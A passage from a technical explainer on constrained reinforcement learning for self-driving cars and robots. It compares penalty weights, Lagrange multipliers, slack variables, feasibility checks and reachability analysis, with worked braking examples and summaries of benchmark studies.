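Part of the explanation is the way Roy and colleagues scale the multipliers. A multiplier can grow very large if the learner takes a long time to satisfy a limit, and this makes training unstable. They showed this by requiring an agent never to touch the ground for 7.5 million steps, which was impossible, and then replacing the requirement with a feasible one. With ordinary multipliers, performance collapsed. They prevented this by making the weights on the reward and all the costs add up to 1:

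λ_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(a₀) + exp(z₁) + ... + exp(z_K)]

The learner adjusts the numbers z_k, and the task reward gets whatever weight is left over. If a₀ is 0 and five unmet constraints each have z_k = 3, the task reward gets a weight of only 1%. The task reward then barely affects learning until the learner meets the constraints, by which time it may have settled on doing nothing.

Roy and colleagues solved this by adding a sixth constraint, that the agent reach its goal in 99% of attempts. They also weighted the task reward by that constraint's multiplier whenever the multiplier was larger than the reward's own weight. If the sixth constraint also has z = 3, the weight on the task reward rises to about 17%. The agent then learned to reach the goal while meeting the other five limits. The method also worked with four behavioural limits in a much larger game world with hills, buildings and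 jump-pads, although training took up to 50 million steps.

The solution changes the problem slightly, because the designer now has to require a minimum amount of progress as well as maximise progress. A minimum is reasonable for a taxi service, but in a snowstorm a 99% arrival rate may be incompatible with the safety limits.

### Competing limits

Each new limit removes some policies from consideration. If five limits each ruled out 60% of policies independently, only about 1% would remain. Real requirements aren't independent, and meeting one sometimes makes another easier to meet. Gentle acceleration, for instance, usually saves fuel and improves comfort. But a car that keeps a longer gap to avoid hard braking may have to change lanes more often when other cars cut in.

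Each multiplier then has to adjust to the effects of the others. In the driving experiment in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, the model first learned to stay on the drivable area, and its progress fell as it did so. After about 2,500 training steps, it was causing more collisions, and the collision multiplier rose sharply. A designer who stopped training early would have seen compliance with one limit improve but missed the later effect on the others.

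Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, try to manage such conflicts separately in each situation. They want the expected future cost to stay within the limit from every state the car can reach, so that safe driving in common situations can't make up for danger in rare ones. Their practical method, Objective Suppression, approximates this by multiplying the task's part of each policy update by:

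exp(−κ × total predicted cost)

At κ = 3, the task keeps 74% of its usual influence when the predicted cost is 0.1, and 5% when it is 1. Each cost gains influence as it becomes more likely. Zhou and colleagues combined this weighting with Recovery RL, an existing method in which a second policy takes over when the predicted risk is too high.

Their tests with a simulated four-legged robot show why a second policy isn't enough. The robot had to reach a target without hitting obstacles or collapsing. The recovery policy ignored collisions when it put a high weight on not collapsing, but with a low weight the robot tended to collapse in front of obstacles. At κ = 3, Objective Suppression reduced collisions from 6.5 to 4.4 and lost 5% of the task reward, with about the same number of collapses. At κ = 1, collisions fell to 2.9, but average collapses rose from 0.42 to 0.54.

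They also tested the method on driving scenarios in CARLA, with these average results:

| Method | Task reward | Collisions | Out-of-lane violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned penalties in the reward | 159 | 0.55 | 63 |
| Recovery RL | 125 | 0.24 | 33 |
| Recovery RL with Objective Suppression | 83 | 0.08 | 13 |

Zhou and colleagues describe the loss of task reward as small, but the loss equals a third of Recovery RL's reward and nearly half of the reward from the tuned penalties. Whether the safer driving is worth this loss depends on the limits, and the Objective Suppression update doesn't contain any. It still has a fixed weight for each cost, and both the weights and κ need tuning. The method changes how strongly the learner responds to danger in each state, but the designer can't use it to specify a particular collision rate.

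Several of the researchers worked at the self-driving company Nuro, and they also tested a variant on the company's driving data. Compared with Recovery RL alone, the variant improved the collision rate by 2% and harsh braking by 38%, and the car travelled further. They then deployed it on real vehicles and report similar performance. This is encouraging for comfort, because the ride became smoother without becoming less safe.

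### Learning the weights for lane keeping

CRLLK, the lane-keeping method by Gao and colleagues, uses the ordinary Lagrangian approach to maximise distance travelled under two constraints. One limits the average distance from the centre of the lane to 5 centimetres, and the other limits collisions to 0.02 per run. Training updates the policy and both multipliers at the same time, because waiting for the policy to settle before each change to the multipliers would take too long in a detailed simulator.

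The vehicle is a Duckiebot, a small robot that steers by camera around a model town. Gao and colleagues compared their method with the same learning algorithm using a fixed reward, across 100 simulated runs for each controller. They tested one version that chooses from a few set actions and another that controls the robot continuously.

| Controller | Distance from lane centre | Collisions per run | Distance reward |
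|---|---|---|---|
| CRLLK, set actions | 6.6 cm | 0.17 | 69.0 |
| Fixed reward, set actions | 9.9 cm | 0.38 | 46.6 |
| CRLLK, continuous | 3.1 cm | 0.05 | 62.4 |
| Fixed reward, continuous | 10.4 cm | 0.34 | 51.3 |

CRLLK did better on every measure, and learning the weights saved the designer from having to search for them. But it met only one of its limits, the lane limit in the continuous version, and its collision rates were 2.5 and 8.5 times the limit. When Gao and colleagues loosened the lane limit to 7.5 centimetres, the robot travelled further and strayed more, so the limit affected the driving even though the robot didn't always meet it. After training in simulation, the policy also steered a real Duckiebot around three courses, one of them with obstacles.

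### Where each quantity belongs

The experiments suggest that designers should use constraints sparingly. Each one requires another cost estimate and another multiplier, and can make the others harder to meet. That is worthwhile if exceeding the limit is unacceptable, but not if the designer only wants less of something. For a passenger car, a sensible division would be:

| Quantity | Where it belongs | Reason |
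|---|---|---|
| Unsafe lane changes and following distances | Constraint at every step | They endanger other people, and the car can check them before it acts. |
| Speed limits, red lights and solid lines | Constraint, ranked below avoiding a collision | The law sets the limits, but the cost function has to include the legal exceptions. |
| Lane changes in 10 seconds | Constraint with a loose limit | A count is easy to check, and a loose limit prevents weaving without stopping normal overtaking. |
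| Jerk and acceleration with seated passengers | Lower priority | There is no clear threshold, and comfort must never prevent emergency braking. |
| Hard braking in ordinary traffic with standing passengers | Constraint, ranked below avoiding a collision | Passengers can fall and injure themselves. |
| Fuel or electricity when supplies are ample | Objective | Less is always better, and the market price gives a reasonable weight. |
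| Energy needed to reach the next charger | Constraint on each trip | The remaining charge sets a real limit, and exceeding it strands the car. |
| Travel time | Objective, with a minimum arrival rate if training stalls | Faster is better, but a learner with many limits may otherwise stay parked. |

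## What happens when the constraints cannot be met

The main objection to constraints is that they don't specify what a controller should do once it can't meet them. A constrained objective ranks only the feasible policies, so when no policy is feasible, it provides no way to choose among them. A weighted sum scores every policy, so it can rank the options even when all of them are terrible.

### Four kinds of infeasibility

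Engineers use the word "infeasible" for four different problems, which need different remedies:

- *No policy meets the limits.* In the example with three driving styles, the cautious style causes 1 near-conflict per 1,000 trips. If the company allows only 0.5, no style or mixture of styles is good enough.
- *No safe action remains.* The car could have met the limit a moment ago, but it is now too close to an obstacle to stop.
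- *The constraints conflict.* A car travelling at 20 metres per second has to brake at 5 metres per second squared to stop for a pedestrian 40 metres away. A comfort limit of 4 makes that impossible, although the car could meet either requirement alone.
- *The learner hasn't found a feasible policy, or misjudges one.* The limits are achievable, but training has not gone far enough or the cost estimate is wrong.

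*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng et al., 2024) distinguishes infeasible states from infeasible policies. A state is infeasible if no policy can meet the constraint from there. A policy is infeasible in a state if following it from there breaks the constraint, even if another policy wouldn't. In the paper's emergency-braking simulation, a policy trained for 50 steps eventually broke the constraint, while one trained for 10,000 steps stayed within it.

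When the bad event is rare, most batches of training trips contain no example of it, so a policy that breaks the limit can look perfect.

Researchers can also create infeasibility by replacing a constraint with a stricter one that is easier to solve. Calvo-Fullana, Chamon and Paternain (2021), in *Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning*, want to limit the chance that a robot leaves a safe region during its first T steps. They limit the discounted time outside the region instead. Discounting makes a late mistake count for little, so the new limit has to be very strict. If the acceptable chance is δ, their proof assumes that some policy has at most this chance of ever leaving the region:

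γ^T × (1 − γ) × δ

With a discount factor of 0.99, 100 steps and an acceptable chance of 1%, the formula gives about 1 in 27,000. If the safest available policy leaves the region in 1 in 1,000 runs, it easily meets the original requirement, but the proof no longer guarantees that any policy can meet the requirement that replaces it.

### A car that can no longer stop

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared. It needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. An obstacle appears 20 metres ahead, and there is no room to steer around it. If the car brakes at b over a distance d, it hits the obstacle at a speed of √(20² − 2 × b × d).

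| Braking | Impact speed | Share of the original kinetic energy left |
|---|---|---|
| Full, 8 m/s² | 8.9 m/s | 20% |
| Half, 4 m/s² | 15.5 m/s | 60% |
| None | 20 m/s | 100% |

All three options violate a constraint that only forbids collisions, so the controller has no basis for choosing among them. If the controller instead minimizes a penalty that grows with impact speed, it brakes fully, which is obviously right.

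This is an advantage, but it comes from grading the harm rather than from using a weight. A reward that deducts 1,000 points for any collision treats all three impacts alike. If it also deducts something for hard braking, the car scores highest by not braking. A designer who uses a constraint can also grade the harm, by limiting impact energy instead of the number of collisions.

Whether a limit can be met also depends on what it covers. A limit on average collisions over all trips can still be met when one car is about to crash, because other trips can make up for it, but a per-step constraint becomes impossible to meet as soon as one car gets too close. The strictest constraints are therefore the most likely to leave a controller with no action that satisfies them in an emergency.

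### What happens to the multiplier

The Lagrangian method raises the multiplier whenever the measured rate of near-conflicts exceeds the limit. If the limit is 0.5 per 1,000 trips and even the safest style causes 1, the multiplier never stops rising. With a step size of 1, it grows by at least 0.5 each round and reaches at least 500 after 1,000 rounds. One near-conflict per 1,000 trips then counts as much as at least 500 seconds of trip time, although the cautious and bold styles differ by only 60 seconds.

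The car responds by driving cautiously all the time, which is sensible when no style meets the limit. But the task reward no longer has enough influence to separate equally safe options. Suppose one of two cautious routes is 10 seconds faster. An error of 0.1 in the estimated near-conflict rate changes the score by 50 seconds, so the learner may easily pick the slower route.

A large multiplier also takes time to come down. If the company loosens the limit to 5, the cautious car is 4 below it, so the multiplier falls by 4 a round and takes 123 rounds to drop from 500 to about 8.57, the correct value for that limit. Roy and colleagues saw performance collapse after they replaced an impossible requirement with an achievable one.

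A rising multiplier doesn't prove that a limit is impossible to meet, though. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) trains a learner to reduce a cost while meeting a minimum level of task success. An untrained learner fails at the task, so the multiplier rises and puts more weight on success, as intended. The method also rescales the weights on success and cost to keep the learner's value estimates bounded, much as Roy and colleagues did, but this doesn't give the term with less weight any more influence.

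Theoretical guarantees also weaken, because many duality results assume a strictly feasible policy. In the three-styles example with a limit of 5, the cautious style's margin of 4 capped the multiplier at 15. With a limit of 1.01, the margin is 0.01 and the cap is 6,000. With a limit of 1, there is no margin, and this argument gives no cap.

A limit of zero on a cost that can't be negative always has this problem, because no policy can get the cost below zero. The measured cost is also never below the limit, so the multiplier can't come down, and a single bad batch early in training raises it permanently.

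When no policy is feasible, the constrained formulation cannot rank the policies, which is the same defect the no-collision rule has. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains that a constrained problem is equivalent to giving each policy the worst score that any choice of multipliers could produce. A policy that breaks a limit gets an infinitely bad score, because a larger multiplier always makes the score worse. All policies that break a limit therefore tie.

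### Finding out whether a feasible policy exists

When there is only one limit, an engineer can test whether it can be met by ignoring the task and training a policy only to minimise the cost. If the best possible policy still exceeds the limit, no policy can meet it. But training may miss the best policy, so a result above the limit doesn't prove that the limit can't be met.

A designer needs to test several limits together, because a car may be able to meet each one separately but not all of them at once. If the designer can list every state and knows the transition probabilities, linear programming can find a policy that meets all the limits or show that none exists. The unknowns are state-action frequencies, as in the early work on constrained MDPs, and each state adds one equation that sets the flow into it equal to the flow out. Solvers can handle such problems efficiently if small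 rounding errors don't change the answer.

This works because the policy may randomise. Szepesvári proves that checking whether a feasible policy exists is NP-hard if the policy may not randomise. The proof reduces the Hamiltonian cycle problem to this check. That problem is to find a route along one-way streets that visits every junction once and returns to the start.

Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 point each time it leaves its depot, and each later step counts half as much as the one before. There are three junctions, including the depot. A robot that repeatedly tours all three leaves the depot every third step, so its return is 1 + 1/8 + 1/64 + ... = 8/7. Now require a return of exactly 8/7. A robot that always makes the same choice at each junction can achieve this only by returning to the depot every third step. It can't visit another junction twice on the way, because it would then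 repeat that loop and never get back, so it must visit all three. A feasible policy of this kind therefore exists exactly when a complete tour exists, and a fast feasibility check would also be a fast way to find out whether there is a tour.

A robot that may randomise can meet both limits even when there is no tour. Suppose the depot connects only to junction B, B also connects to C, and both connections are two-way. If the robot always goes back to the depot from B, its return is 4/3. If it always goes on to C, it never reaches the depot again and its return is 1. If it goes back with probability 3/7 each time it is at B, its return is exactly 8/7. Randomising makes the check easier because a feasible policy no longer has to contain a solution to the route problem.

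The easy case also requires all the costs to use the same discount factor. Szepesvári cites a theorem Eugene Feinberg published in 2000, showing that checking feasibility is NP-hard again when many constraints have different discount factors. A designer who counts lane changes over seconds and fuel use over a whole trip might want different discount factors for the two. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, so particular problems may still be easy. But a learned driving policy has far too many states to list, so engineers usually can't run an exact test anyway.

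### Staying where safety is still possible

The best way to handle the car 20 metres from an obstacle is to keep it from getting into that position. If the obstacle is visible at 30 metres, the car has 5 metres to spare and can wait a quarter of a second before braking fully.

A planner that doesn't look far enough ahead misses that chance. The one-second check in Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' 2016 design had this weakness, and so did a planner that looked five steps ahead in Yang and colleagues' braking simulation. Every plan in the simulation met the constraint until the car could no longer avoid violating it.

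One solution is a longer horizon, which for the car at 20 metres per second must cover at least the 2.5 seconds needed to stop. Another is to require that every plan end with the car at rest and clear of the obstacle. If the car has one such plan, at the next step it can follow the rest of that plan and then stay stopped. A feasible plan now guarantees a feasible plan later, as long as the world behaves as predicted. Control engineers call this property *recursive feasibility*.

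Wachi and colleagues mention a similar idea for robots that explore unfamiliar places, where an algorithm requires the robot to be able to return to its safe starting state. (Wachi and colleagues point out that ordinary learning methods assume that every state remains reachable, which isn't true after a catastrophic action.)

*Reachability analysis* finds the states from which safety can be maintained, the set that Massiani and colleagues call the viability kernel. It starts with a safety margin g for each state, which is negative if the state is a failure. It then works backwards with this rule:

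S(state) = the smaller of g(state) and the best S that the controller can guarantee at the next step

The guarantee has to hold against the worst disturbance, such as the hardest braking by another driver. The calculation gives the lowest margin on the rest of the trip if the controller does as well as it can against that disturbance. For the braking car, the margin can be measured as the distance left after a full stop, which is the current distance minus v²/16, where v is the speed in metres per second. At 20 m/s, a car 30 metres away has a margin of 5 metres and can stop in time, but a car 20 metres away has a margin of −5 metres and cannot.

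This calculation is easy for two quantities, distance and speed. With 100 values for each, there are 10,000 states. With six quantities there are a trillion, and describing a busy road takes many more than six. Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate S. This lets them handle larger problems, but they lose the guarantee.

Whether the constraints can be met also depends on what the designer considers possible. If a pedestrian could step out from behind a van 5 metres ahead, a car that starts braking instantly can travel at no more than 8.9 metres per second. If the pedestrian could appear 1 metre ahead, the maximum is 4 metres per second. If someone could appear directly in front of the bumper at any time, no moving car is safe. The designer therefore has to exclude some possibilities, as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does by assuming a limit on how hard other drivers brake,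 and accepts some risk with each exclusion.

### Fallback manoeuvres and recovery

If a planner's plans always end safely, the car has a fallback when the next calculation fails or finds no feasible plan. It follows the rest of the previous plan and stops. Kamran's safety check likewise blocks any action that would leave the car without an emergency manoeuvre.

The fallback can fail if the information it was based on is wrong or out of date. If a pedestrian steps out after the car made its last plan, following that plan may end in a collision. The safest fallback also depends on where the car is, since stopping in a motorway lane creates a new hazard.

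*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) raises a problem with safety filters that take over from a policy trained without regard to safety. The policy repeatedly selects actions that would cross the safety boundary and the filter repeatedly overrides them, which produces jerky movements. For example, a passenger would feel a car repeatedly accelerate towards a lorry and then brake.

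Another approach is to change the constraint once the car is unsafe. Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, use a safety index that is positive in unsafe states and rises as the car gets too close to another vehicle or approaches it too fast. In a safe state, the next state must also be safe. In an unsafe state, the index must fall by some minimum amount. If the index is 5 and the minimum is 0.5, the next value must be below 4.5. The car may still be able to meet this target. If it can't, the penalty grows with the amount by which it misses, so braking can still reduce the penalty when a crash is unavoidable.

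They also train a network to give a separate multiplier for each state. In theory the multiplier is zero where the constraint has no effect, finite at the edge of the safe region and infinite where the constraint can't be met. In practice they treat any value above a chosen threshold as infinite. The growth that ruins training with a single multiplier therefore serves as a warning that the constraint may be impossible to meet in particular states. But a high value may also mean that the network hasn't yet learned to handle the state. They also didn't formally prove that their index always leaves a safe action available.

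### The unified Bellman operator

Rao and colleagues try to avoid a separate filter by combining safety and reward in the values that the policy learns from. The learner estimates two things for each action. The safety estimate S measures the worst margin that the current policy will encounter afterwards. The joint value Q measures future task reward, but the safety estimate caps it. Leaving out the notation for disturbances, the update is:

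Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) × min(r, g) + γ × min(r + expected best Q at the next state, S(s, a))

When γ is close to 1, the second term almost entirely determines the joint value. Suppose overtaking has an estimated reward of 40 points and a safety estimate of −3, while staying behind has an estimated reward of 25 points and a safety estimate of 200. The joint values are about −3 and 25, so the car stays behind. More progress from overtaking wouldn't change this, because its safety estimate caps its joint value at about −3.

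The safety estimate S has to track the current policy, which changes with Q, so Rao and colleagues update S faster than Q. For problems with finitely many states, they prove that the learner converges to a policy that earns the most reward among those that stay safe against every disturbance. This guarantee requires training to reach values close enough to a safe configuration and the machine to start in the viability kernel.

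The method still contains a number that works much like a penalty weight. If staying behind had a safety estimate of only 10, the cap would reduce its value from 25 to 10, even though it is perfectly safe. To prevent this, the designer multiplies all safety margins by a factor K. The proof needs K to be at least:

K* = (2 − γ) × R_max / [(1 − γ) × δ]

R_max is the highest reward per step, and δ is the smallest safety value that any of the safe policies under consideration reaches. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, K* is 1,010 when δ = 0.1 and 10,100 when δ = 0.01. If δ is zero, no finite K guarantees the best safe return, although under a further condition the loss shrinks as K grows. Rao and colleagues warn that a large K can make the calculation unstable and recommend tuning K as high as is practical.

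They tested a neural-network version on 11 simulated robot tasks in which an adversary tried to make the robot fail. Over 1,500 test runs per task, the average cost was zero on seven tasks and at most 0.03 on the other four. The method scored higher than a safety filter on ten of the 11 tasks. The standard constrained methods were much less reliable. On one task, a Lagrangian method scored 2,214 points against the new method's 1,783, but at an average cost of 153. However, the comparison used a cost limit of zero, which is the hardest case for a Lagrangian method because its multiplier can never fall.

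The cap may also help when a car can no longer avoid a crash. Every action then has a negative safety estimate, but the estimates still differ. If the margin measured impact speed, full braking would rank highest. The theorems don't cover this situation. With neural networks, they no longer guarantee safety even inside the viability kernel.

### Slack variables and exact penalties

In *model predictive control* (MPC), a controller optimises a short plan, carries out the first action and then plans again. If the constraints can't all be met, the optimiser returns no plan, and the machine has no new command. Engineers commonly avoid this by adding a *slack variable* to each constraint that the controller may break if necessary. The slack measures the size of the violation, and the objective penalises it.

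Suppose the car at 20 metres per second has to stop for an obstacle 40 metres away. It needs to brake at 5 metres per second squared or harder, and the designer measures discomfort as the square of the braking, b². With a slack variable s and a charge ρ, the problem becomes:

minimise b² + ρ × s, subject to b ≥ 5 − s, s ≥ 0 and b ≤ 8

The limit of 8 has no slack because the brakes can't physically exceed it. If ρ is 6, the best choice is b = 3, since braking harder would increase discomfort by more than it reduces the slack penalty. The car then hits the obstacle at 12.6 metres per second, even though it had room to stop. If ρ is above 10, the best choice is b = 5, the same as with the hard constraint. Such a penalty is called *exact*, because it doesn't change the solution when the original constraints can be met.

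Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2000), in *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control*, studied how large the penalty for violating a constraint has to be. Wu and Braatz (2024), in *An Execution-time-certified QP Algorithm for $\ell_1$ penalty-based Soft-constrained MPC*, explain that if the penalty is proportional to the violation, the penalty per unit of violation must exceed the largest Lagrange multiplier in the original problem. In the example, that multiplier is 10, because at b = 5 each extra unit of required braking adds about 10 units of discomfort.

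A penalty on the squared slack doesn't have this property. With ρ = 100, the car minimises b² + 100 × s² and brakes at 4.95, so it hits the obstacle at about 2 metres per second. The penalty on the last bit of slack is too small to outweigh the discomfort of braking harder. Only an infinite weight would eliminate the violation.

The penalty weight is hard to choose because the multiplier changes with the situation and the designer doesn't know it beforehand. A weight of 12 is enough when the obstacle is 40 metres away. At 25 metres the car needs its full braking of 8, and the multiplier is 16. At 20 metres the car can't stop in time, and a weight of 12 makes it brake at only 6, so it crashes at 12.6 metres per second instead of the 8.9 it would reach under full braking. A weight above 16 makes the car brake correctly in all three cases.

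Kerrigan and Maciejowski calculate a sufficient penalty by solving a series of linear programs over a bounded range of states. Wu and Braatz consider this method complicated and suggest tuning the penalty like any other weight. Simply choosing a large penalty instead can do harm, as Wills and Heath show with an example in *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control*.

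Softening a constraint guarantees that the controller always has an answer. Wu and Braatz also guarantee how long the calculation takes. For a plan with 100 constraints and a tolerance of one in a million, their formula gives 333 iterations, whatever the situation on the road. They set higher penalties for exceeding physical limits such as maximum braking, so that the optimiser doesn't choose a plan that avoids a collision only by braking harder than the car can.

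Fischer and colleagues' motorway planner uses two sets of slack variables. One lets the planner break the collision constraints when no plan can meet them. The other lets it enter a safety zone around another vehicle, but only if necessary.

### Relaxing a limit at a price

Slack variables relax the constraints on a single plan. *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2024) applies a similar idea to limits on expected totals, for designers who don't know in advance which limits are achievable. It builds on *Resilient Constrained Learning*, which relaxes the requirements on a machine-learning model by weighing the gain in performance against a penalty set by the user.

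The designer sets a desired limit and a penalty for loosening it. The learning algorithm then optimizes the policy and the limit together, loosening the limit until loosening it slightly more would add as much penalty as task reward.

In the three-styles example, if the car may mix the cautious and bold styles, each extra near-conflict allowed per 1,000 trips cuts average trip time by 8.57 seconds. Suppose the designer wants a limit of 0.5, which cannot be met, and adds a penalty of 5 × u² seconds for loosening it by u. The penalty grows by 10 × u seconds per unit of u, which matches the 8.57 seconds saved when u = 0.86, so the limit becomes 1.36 and the trip time about 357 seconds. With a penalty of only u² seconds, the limit becomes 4.79 and the trip time about 328 seconds.

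Ding and colleagues prove that this balance point exists under mild conditions, and that it is unique if the penalty for relaxation is strictly convex, meaning that each further relaxation of the same size adds more to the penalty than the last. Their duality result requires a strictly feasible policy, one that meets every limit with room to spare, only for the relaxed problem. That requirement is much easier to satisfy because the learner can loosen an impossible limit until such a policy exists. They also prove that two algorithms converge to the solution.

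The method's main drawback for safety is that it may loosen a limit the car could have met. Suppose the designer wants an achievable limit of 5 and again uses a penalty of 5 × u² seconds. A small relaxation adds almost no penalty, so the learner raises the limit to 5.86. Relaxing an achievable limit is reasonable when dividing a robot's time between several regions, but it would be hard to defend for a legal limit. It also doesn't help the car 20 metres from an obstacle, because the relaxed limit applies to an average over trips.

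### Breaking the least important constraint first

When constraints conflict, someone has to decide which one to relax. In Kalweit and colleagues' motorway driving system, safety takes priority over the keep-right rule. Rulebooks apply the same kind of ranking to long lists of rules.

In *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning*, Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya (2026) build a ranking of the constraints into training. Their simulated car learns to drive around an oval track by copying an expert driver, and a pedestrian sometimes steps onto a crossing a short distance ahead. One constraint limits total acceleration, and another requires enough braking to stop before the pedestrian. These constraints conflict in some emergencies, and deleting those emergencies from the training data would remove the examples from which the car can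 learn emergency braking.

When two constraints conflict, the ordinary augmented Lagrangian method treats them equally. It shifts them just enough to make them compatible, minimising the sum of the squared shifts. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second must brake at 8 metres per second squared to stop before a pedestrian 25 metres ahead, but its acceleration limit is 4. The method shifts each constraint by 2, so the car brakes at 6. This violates both original constraints, and the car hits the pedestrian at 10 metres per second.

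Andrews and colleagues instead let the penalty on the acceleration limit shrink relative to the penalty on pedestrian safety as training continues. They prove that if the problem is convex and some policy can meet the safety constraint, the trained car meets that constraint, breaks the acceleration limit as little as safety allows, and copies the expert as closely as it can within those two requirements. If both constraints can be met together, the method solves the original problem.

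| Training | Braking in the made-up example | Impact speed in the made-up example | Collision rate in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration limit only | 4 m/s² | 14.1 m/s | 31% |
| Both constraints, equal priority | 6 m/s² | 10 m/s | 14% |
| Both constraints, pedestrian first | 8 m/s² | 0 | 0% |

The expert collided in 18% of cases because it sometimes braked too gently. Adding only an acceleration limit made the car more dangerous than the expert it learned from. Although the experiment is small and the proof doesn't cover neural networks, the result is good evidence that the order in which a controller relaxes constraints can matter more than whether the designer includes them.

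The proof for the ranking requires that the car can meet the safety constraint, so it doesn't cover the obstacle at 20 metres. In that case, the designer still needs a penalty that grows with the severity of the crash.

### How much of the weighted sum comes back

Critics can fairly say that slack variables bring back the penalty weight, ρ. Wu and Braatz's analysis shows that softening the constraints limits each Lagrange multiplier to between zero and ρ. If a multiplier below ρ is enough to make the car meet the constraint, the multiplier takes that value, and the exact size of ρ has no effect. Otherwise, the multiplier stays at ρ, and the controller balances the violation against its other objectives with a fixed weight.

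A soft constraint is therefore a weighted sum in an emergency, but not in ordinary driving if the penalty is high enough, because the penalty applies only to the amount over the limit. At the junction with four made-up policies and a limit of 4 collisions per 10,000 crossings, any penalty above 625 points for each collision over the limit selects the ordinary policy.

The charge can still be too low if the reward changes. Suppose the charge is 1,000 and an engineer doubles the task reward. The pushy policy, which exceeds the limit by 16 collisions in 10,000 crossings, now scores 18 − 1.6 = 16.4, while the ordinary policy scores 16, so the car breaks a limit that it could have met. A charge of 10,000 would have prevented this by a wide margin. With a plain weighted sum, the designer can't get the same protection from a very large weight, because the weight also applies to collisions within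 the limit. A weight of 10,000 gives the patient policy the highest score, and above 60,000 the car stays parked.

Resilient constraints are closer to a weighted sum, since they loosen a safety limit whenever the gain in reward outweighs the penalty for loosening it, even if the original limit is achievable. A strict ranking gives up less safety because it never weakens a safety constraint to improve comfort.

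Unlike a weighted sum, slack variables also record which limit the plan broke and by how much. If the penalty on slack is known to be high enough, a positive slack also shows that no available plan could have met all the limits. An investigator can then ask why the car was in that position, for example whether it had been driving too fast to stop within its sensor range.

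## What comparative experiments show

To find out whether a constraint works better than a penalty weight, researchers should train two versions of the same controller that differ only in the objective. Both need the same learning algorithm, simulator and amount of training, and the penalty weight needs as much tuning as the constrained method's settings. Each version also needs several training runs with different *seeds*, the numbers that start the computer's random choices, because the same program can learn to drive well in one run and badly in the next. Researchers have to report both return and violations, because a controller can avoid collisions by keeping the car parked.

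Comparative experiments often don't tune the weight on the safety cost. Many compare a constrained learner with one whose reward leaves out the cost, which is equivalent to a weighted sum with a weight of zero. In the example with three driving styles, that learner drives boldly and has 8 near-conflicts per 1,000 trips. A constrained learner that meets a limit of 5 is bound to be safer, but the comparison doesn't show how a weight of 9 or 12 would have done. A fair comparison would use the weight that earns the highest return while meeting the same limit. Kalweit and colleagues came close to this on their simulated motorway, where they tried 50 weight settings for each kind of penalty.

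### Safety Gym and its successors

Ray and colleagues ran the best-known early comparison in 2019, using OpenAI's Safety Gym. Safety Gym has three simulated robots: one that turns and slides, one with two driven wheels and one with four legs. Each has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box among hazards whose positions change from run to run. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, and the limit on its expected cost was 25.

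"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) compared two standard learners that ignored the cost, the same two learners with a Lagrange multiplier, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which tries to keep every update within the cost limit. The learners that ignored the cost earned the most reward but had far too many violations. The Lagrangian versions brought the cost down to roughly the limit but earned much less reward. CPO's cost usually stayed above the limit because its estimate of how an update would change the cost was too inaccurate. The finding about CPO carries some weight because Achiam had also co-invented the method.

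This test compared constrained methods well, but the only fixed weight it included was zero. Its ranking also hasn't held up in every study. In Tetteh and Fleming's tests, CPO was the only algorithm to meet the limit on average.

In 2025 Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested a new penalty method, IP3O, against eight constrained methods and one learner that ignored the cost. Older penalty methods charge only for the overrun, so the learner gets no warning until it has crossed the limit. Hazra and colleagues argue that this sudden change makes training unstable. IP3O also gives a little credit for staying below the limit. If x is the amount by which the expected cost exceeds the limit, the penalty is a fixed factor η times:

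f(x) = x if x ≥ 0, and α × (e^(x/α) − 1) if x < 0

With α = 0.5, a policy that is 0.5 below the limit gets a credit of 0.32, and one that is 2 below gets 0.49. The credit always stays below 0.5, so the robot gains little by becoming extremely cautious.

Hazra and colleagues state that any η at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier leads to a solution of the constrained problem. This is only approximately true in the three-styles example, where the multiplier is 8.57. With η = 12 and α = 0.5, the best mixture of styles has about 4.83 near-conflicts per 1,000 trips instead of the permitted 5, because extra safety still increases the reward at the limit. Each trip takes 1.4 seconds longer on average, which most designers would accept.

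IP3O's results depended on α. On robots that had to run fast without exceeding a speed limit, IP3O stayed within its cost limit with α = 0.5. Two other methods earned more reward on two of the robots but broke the limit. On tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, Hazra and colleagues used α = 0.1, and the robots earned more reward on the goal tasks but often broke the limit. On a third group of tasks they used α = 1, and IP3O had the best compliance overall, with slightly less reward. When they lowered α from 0.5 to 0.1 on two of the running robots, violations became frequent, although the cost limit stayed at 25. An engineer who uses IP3O therefore still has to tune α, which has no obvious meaning.

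Hazra and colleagues also report that most of the older methods had trouble finding a consistently safe policy on the third group of tasks, because training oscillated near the limit. A common remedy for Lagrangian methods comes from control engineering. The ordinary multiplier adds up past overruns, so it reacts late. In 2020 Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel added one term for the current overrun and another for how fast the cost is rising. If the cost climbs from 20 to 24 under a limit of 25, the ordinary multiplier is still falling, but the term for the rise can already push the combined multiplier up.

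### Constrained driving in simulation

The simulator MetaDrive builds random road maps from curves, junctions, ramps and roundabouts. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, used it to train a car under two constraints. The long-term constraint limits the expected cost of a trip, where each collision or lane departure costs 1. The short-term one requires the next five states to be free of danger, as judged by a separate network, and each constraint has its own multiplier. They tested the car on 20 maps it had never seen, alongside other methods:

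| Method | Trips completed | Cost per trip |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, cost ignored | 71% | 15.25 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 63% | 2.56 |
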